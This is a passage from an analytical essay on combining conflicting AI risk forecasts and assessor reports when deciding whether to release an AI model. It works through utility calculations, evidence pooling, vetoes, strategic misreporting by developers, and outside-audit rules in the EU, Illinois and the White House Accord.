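The second revision adds to the first only to the extent that it draws on different evidence, as with the two evaluators' tests, and these forecasters shared much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's investigation of Anthropic the biggest single source of their revision. Earlier revisions also relied heavily on METR, whose time-horizon measurements accounted for most of the shift in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra used the same measurements to conclude that her January forecasts were much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) also cites them, but its author had some separate evidence, having seen demonstrations of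 AI completing very large programming tasks. Sentinel's forecasters presumably know METR's work as well. If METR has overestimated the pace at Anthropic, many of these forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

A group can still add something by interpreting shared evidence carefully. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. They extrapolated several trends, and most of the resulting dates for a superhuman AI researcher fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations are not independent, since several use recent measurements or reports from Anthropic, but their agreement shows that the conclusion does not depend on one choice of curve.

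They also kept only the runs of their simulation model that matched the speed-up of 1.7, and these gave a median of February 2027. However, even in the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the model. Someone who had been 90% confident in the model, and whose alternative gave the speed-up a 30% chance, should become about 55% confident in it. Lifland and colleagues recognised the problem and looked for the model's mistake, but reached no strong conclusion.

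Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the AI Futures Project's older scenario, *AI 2027*, depends on the measure. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Forecasts from the institute's panel are still far from these dates. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and, if so, expected it in 2050. A single person with both views would give it a 40% chance by 2050, so the overall median is later still. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition, which requires the system to be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Another part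 comes from timing, since the experts answered six months before METR published its investigation. If the institute repeats the question after the experts have read METR's report, a move most of the way towards 2027 would mean they had mainly lacked the evidence, while answers still near 2050 would mean the disagreement is about how to interpret it.

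## A release decision under conflicting reports

A regulator often has to act before the parties settle their disagreements. Suppose that it must either release a new AI model or hold it back. Release has a utility of 1 if the model is safe and −4 if it is dangerous, and holding has a utility of 0. If *q* is the probability that the model is dangerous, release is worth

(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 1 − 5*q*,

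so the regulator should release the model if *q* is below 20%.

The developer reports a 12% probability of danger, an auditor reports 15%, and a government institute reports 18%. With these utilities, the expected utility of release is +0.40, +0.25 and +0.10 respectively, so all three parties favour it.

### Two histories behind the same reports

Suppose first that the parties all saw the same test results and differ only in how they interpret them. The regulator then has no further evidence to collect from them. If it has no reason to trust one party's interpretation more than another's, it can reasonably average the reports to 15% and release the model.

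Now suppose all three started at 10% and then ran separate tests that gave independent evidence. The developer's test multiplied the odds of danger by 1.23, the auditor's by 1.59 and the institute's by 1.98. Together they multiply the odds by 3.85, from 1/9 to about 0.43, a probability of about 30%. Release is then worth −0.50, so the regulator should hold the model back, even though every party was right to advise release given the evidence it had seen.

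The three numbers are the same in both histories, so the regulator can't choose between 15% and 30% by studying them more carefully. It needs to know where the parties started. With independent evidence and a starting point of 15% instead of 10%, the combined figure would be 14.5% and release would be right. The decision changes at a starting point of about 12.7%.

The regulator also needs to know how much the evidence overlaps. Holding the release can be right even if the reports aren't fully independent. If the parties started at 10% and their three reports contain as much evidence as two independent tests of average strength, the probability is about 21%, just above the threshold.

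If the regulator can't find out which history is true, it can still estimate the probability of each. Release is worth +0.25 in the first history and −0.50 in the second, so the regulator should hold if it thinks the second is more than one-third likely. If the second has a probability of one-quarter, an immediate release is worth about 0.06. If the regulator first found out which history was true, it could release in the first and hold in the second, which is worth about 0.19. Asking the parties what they saw is therefore worthwhile if the delay loses no more than one-eighth of the value of a safe release.

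### When the parties' values differ

So far everyone has had the same utilities. Now suppose the parties disagree about how bad a dangerous release would be, and each gives the regulator only a recommendation.

| | Probability of danger | Utility of a dangerous release | Expected utility of release | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 12% | −2 | +0.64 | Release |
| Auditor | 15% | −4 | +0.25 | Release |
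| Institute | 18% | −6 | −0.26 | Hold |

The institute would change its advice if it accepted either the auditor's utility of −4 or the developer's 12%. A regulator that sees only "hold" can't tell whether to discuss the evidence or the seriousness of the harm with the institute.

Mongin's insurer had to rely on its experts' rankings because it didn't know how to elicit their probabilities. A regulator that can ask for probabilities does better to collect only those and set the utilities itself. If it uses −4, all three reports fall below the 20% threshold and the disagreement about release disappears. Mongin's impossibility no longer applies either, because it requires the parties to differ in their values as well as their probabilities. The regulator may now hold back a model that every party would release by its own standards, but overriding a panel of assessors in this way is easier to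 defend than overriding an electorate.

However, the choice of utility can then decide the case. Release is right even at 30% if the regulator uses the developer's −2, and holding is right even at 15% if it uses the institute's −6. The regulator's judgement about the evidence affects the decision only if its figure for the utility of a dangerous release is between about −2.3 and −5.7. It should therefore set this figure before it sees the reports, so that it can't pick one to get the answer it wants.

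The parties must also mean the same thing by "dangerous", and a legal definition can help. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. An assessor who ignored that exclusion would be estimating the probability of a different event, so averaging that estimate with the others would make little sense.

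Spurious unanimity is a small problem here because the probabilities are close. If the parties valued a dangerous release differently but all still favoured release, averaging their probabilities and utilities could reverse their advice only if release was worth at most about 0.03 to them on average. The reversal was large in the race between the two developers, whose probabilities were far apart. Complementary ignorance is more serious in this case because it can raise the probability from 15% to 30% even when everyone has the same values.

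### Consent and vetoes

People sometimes defend unanimity as a safeguard, arguing that nobody should release a model over an assessor's objection. That argument supports a consent procedure, under which the regulator may release the model only if every assessor agrees. The Pareto principle is a different requirement, under which the assessors' agreement is enough for the regulator to prefer release.

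A regulator can adopt the Pareto principle without giving each assessor a veto, or the reverse. If everyone has the same utilities, a regulator that averages probabilities obeys the Pareto principle but may still release a model over one assessor's objection. A regulator that requires every assessor's consent and then examines the combined evidence would respect every veto, but it would violate the Pareto principle by withholding the model at 30%.

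The simplest consent procedure releases a model whenever nobody objects. If all the assessors use the regulator's utilities, the decision depends only on the highest reported probability, as it does under the worst-case rule for a range of probabilities. A weaker procedure gives a veto to only one assessor, such as the institute. The table compares these procedures with averaging the probabilities and with pooling the evidence behind them. In the last column, the assessors each start at 10% and see independent evidence, after which the developer reports 5%, the auditor 25% and the institute 8%.

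| Procedure | 12%, 15%, 18%, same evidence | 12%, 15%, 18%, independent evidence | 5%, 25%, 8%, independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assessor must consent | Release | Release | Hold |
| Only the institute has a veto | Release | Release | Release |
| Average the probabilities | Release (15%) | Release (15%) | Release (13%) |
| Pool the evidence | Release (15%) | Hold (30%) | Release (11%) |

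The consent procedure makes both kinds of mistake. It releases the model in the middle column because no single assessor has enough evidence to object. It holds the model in the last column because of one worrying test result, although the other two results nearly cancel it out. Vetoes protect the public against a danger that one assessor can see alone, but they miss one that appears only when the assessors combine what they know.

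Adding vetoes also has a drawback that depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose each assessor wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and fails to object to 40% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| | One veto | Three vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models blocked | 10% | 27% |
| Dangerous models released | 40% | 6% |
| Average utility if one model in ten is dangerous | 0.65 | 0.63 |
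| Average utility if one model in five is dangerous | 0.40 | 0.53 |

If all the assessors rely on the same data from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and three vetoes will work much like one. The developer's own veto also adds little, since a developer that has asked to release its model is unlikely to object.

Pooling the evidence gives the best answer in every column, but it requires the most cooperation because the assessors have to disclose their starting points and test results, including any that a developer may regard as trade secrets. In practice, each assessor could report privately, see all the evidence, and then report again. In the middle column, honest assessors who agreed on how to read the tests would then all recommend holding the model, so every procedure in the table would give the right answer.

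### Reports from interested parties

All these procedures can fail if the parties don't report what they believe. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* proves that, except in trivial cases, every pooling rule is manipulable if it preserves consensus and doesn't simply copy one party. A rule is manipulable if a party can sometimes move the group's probability for some proposition towards its own by misreporting its probabilities.

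With averaging, a party can easily move the result to its own estimate by misreporting. The institute believes 18%, and honest reports average 15%. If the institute reports 27% instead, the average rises to 18%. The developer could lower the average to its own 12% by reporting 3%.

If all three parties report strategically, the institute gets the average it wants. The developer and the auditor both want a lower average than the institute does, but they can't report less than zero. The only stable outcome is for them to report 0% while the institute reports 54%, which gives an average of 18%. For unlikely harms, averaging therefore leaves much more room to exaggerate a risk than to play it down. Under geometric pooling, where one very low report pulls the result down, the developer would have far more influence.

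The median of three reports on a single yes-or-no question is one of the exceptions. It stays at 15% whether the institute reports 27% or 90%. But medians can be inconsistent when the regulator needs probabilities for several connected events. The median is also 15% in both histories, so the regulator can't use it to detect the 30% risk.

Multiplying independent evidence gives the right answer when the reports are honest, but in this case a small lie can reverse the decision. If the developer reports 7% instead of 12%, the combined probability falls from 30% to 19%, and the regulator releases the model. The regulator can guard against this by checking whether the decision changes without the developer's report. The auditor's and institute's reports alone give 26%, so the regulator should still hold back the model.

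The theorem assumes that each party only wants the group to share its belief. A developer with money at stake may want the group to believe something the developer does not. Suppose the developer believes 30%, the auditor 15% and the institute 18%. Honest reports average 21%, and the regulator holds the release. The developer only has to report 26% to bring the average below 20%.

Regulators might try to discourage such lies with a scoring rule, which rewards or penalises forecasters according to what happens. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier rule, for example, the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability of danger and the outcome, which is 1 for danger and 0 for safety. A forecaster who believes *p* but reports *r* increases its expected penalty by (*r* − *p*)².

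A small lie adds very little to the expected penalty. Reporting 26% instead of 30% adds 0.0016. Suppose that release is worth $1 billion to the developer, and that the regulator could learn the truth about every model, released or not. The penalty for being completely wrong would have to exceed $625 billion to make this lie unprofitable. The Illinois act caps civil penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations can include materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

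The regulator often won't learn the truth about a model it holds back. If it scores only the models it releases, an auditor with no stake in release can avoid every penalty by reporting a risk high enough to keep the model off the market. A scoring rule that is proper for weather forecasts may then encourage assessors to be too cautious, while the developer still has a strong reason to understate the risk.

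Rare harms create a further difficulty. Suppose each of many releases has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and one assessor honestly reports 1% while another reports 0.1%. The second assessor scores better whenever no disaster happens. If the releases are independent, there is about an even chance that the first 69 pass without a disaster and the second assessor scores better on every one. A disaster would reverse the ranking, but only after the harm has occurred, and the company responsible may be unable to pay for it.

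Test results are easier to check than probabilities because the regulator can rerun a test. This is another reason to collect the evidence itself, although a developer can still choose which results to hand over. Rules about access and payment therefore matter as much as the formula for combining the reports.

### What current rules ask of outside assessors

The European Union, Illinois and the White House each now have rules that provide for outside assessment of advanced AI, but assessors answer different questions under each set.

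| | Status | What the outside assessor examines | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The model | Evaluators must be independent |
| Illinois act | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Whether the developer complies with the act's safety requirements | No financial interest in either direction, and no payment that depends on the result |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Required but not defined |

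The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to requiring the kind of evidence that the regulator in the example needs. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The chapter's Appendix 3.5 requires companies that sign the code to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

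Signatories also commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. The company must therefore form its own probability, using the outside evaluators' findings as part of its evidence. The testing requirement and its exemptions determine whether an outsider examines the model, but not how the company should revise its estimate if the outsider disagrees.

Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. It goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

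The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. This is a different question from whether a model is safe. If the framework permits release at a 25% probability of danger, the developer could release a model at that probability and receive a favourable audit, even though a regulator with a 20% threshold would hold the same model. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act doesn't require those parties to give a probability.

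The Illinois General Assembly's act contains no rule for combining conflicting findings. It requires only one auditor each year, so conflicts may seldom arise within the audit itself, but the auditor could still disagree with an evaluator who had tested the model. The act doesn't make release depend on a favourable audit, so the developer would normally decide what to do.

Some of the act's provisions would help with interested reporting. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Other provisions could make evidence harder to pool, because they let the developer restrict copying and note-taking, require the auditor to work on site, and redact the report before publishing it or sending it to the state. An auditor who saw a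 worrying result might therefore be unable to show it to the institute.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that six American AI companies signed the White House Accord's voluntary commitments in September 2026. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is asked to engage an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors. The quoted wording makes this committee the observer but gives no method for weighing conflicting reports.

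The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the hiring deadline and release several models before its board received an outside report.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them, and a narrow assessment could leave out the most serious risks. Desai also argues that an evaluator must be free to report the original risk clearly, even when the developer disputes the finding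 or presses for a narrower scope.

Desai wants assessors to publish their scope, methods and limitations. The Illinois act already requires part of this, since each audit report must describe its methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. If the three parties in the example had to do the same for their risk estimates, and also state their starting probabilities, the regulator could see how far their evidence overlapped and judge whether the risk was closer to 15% or 30%.
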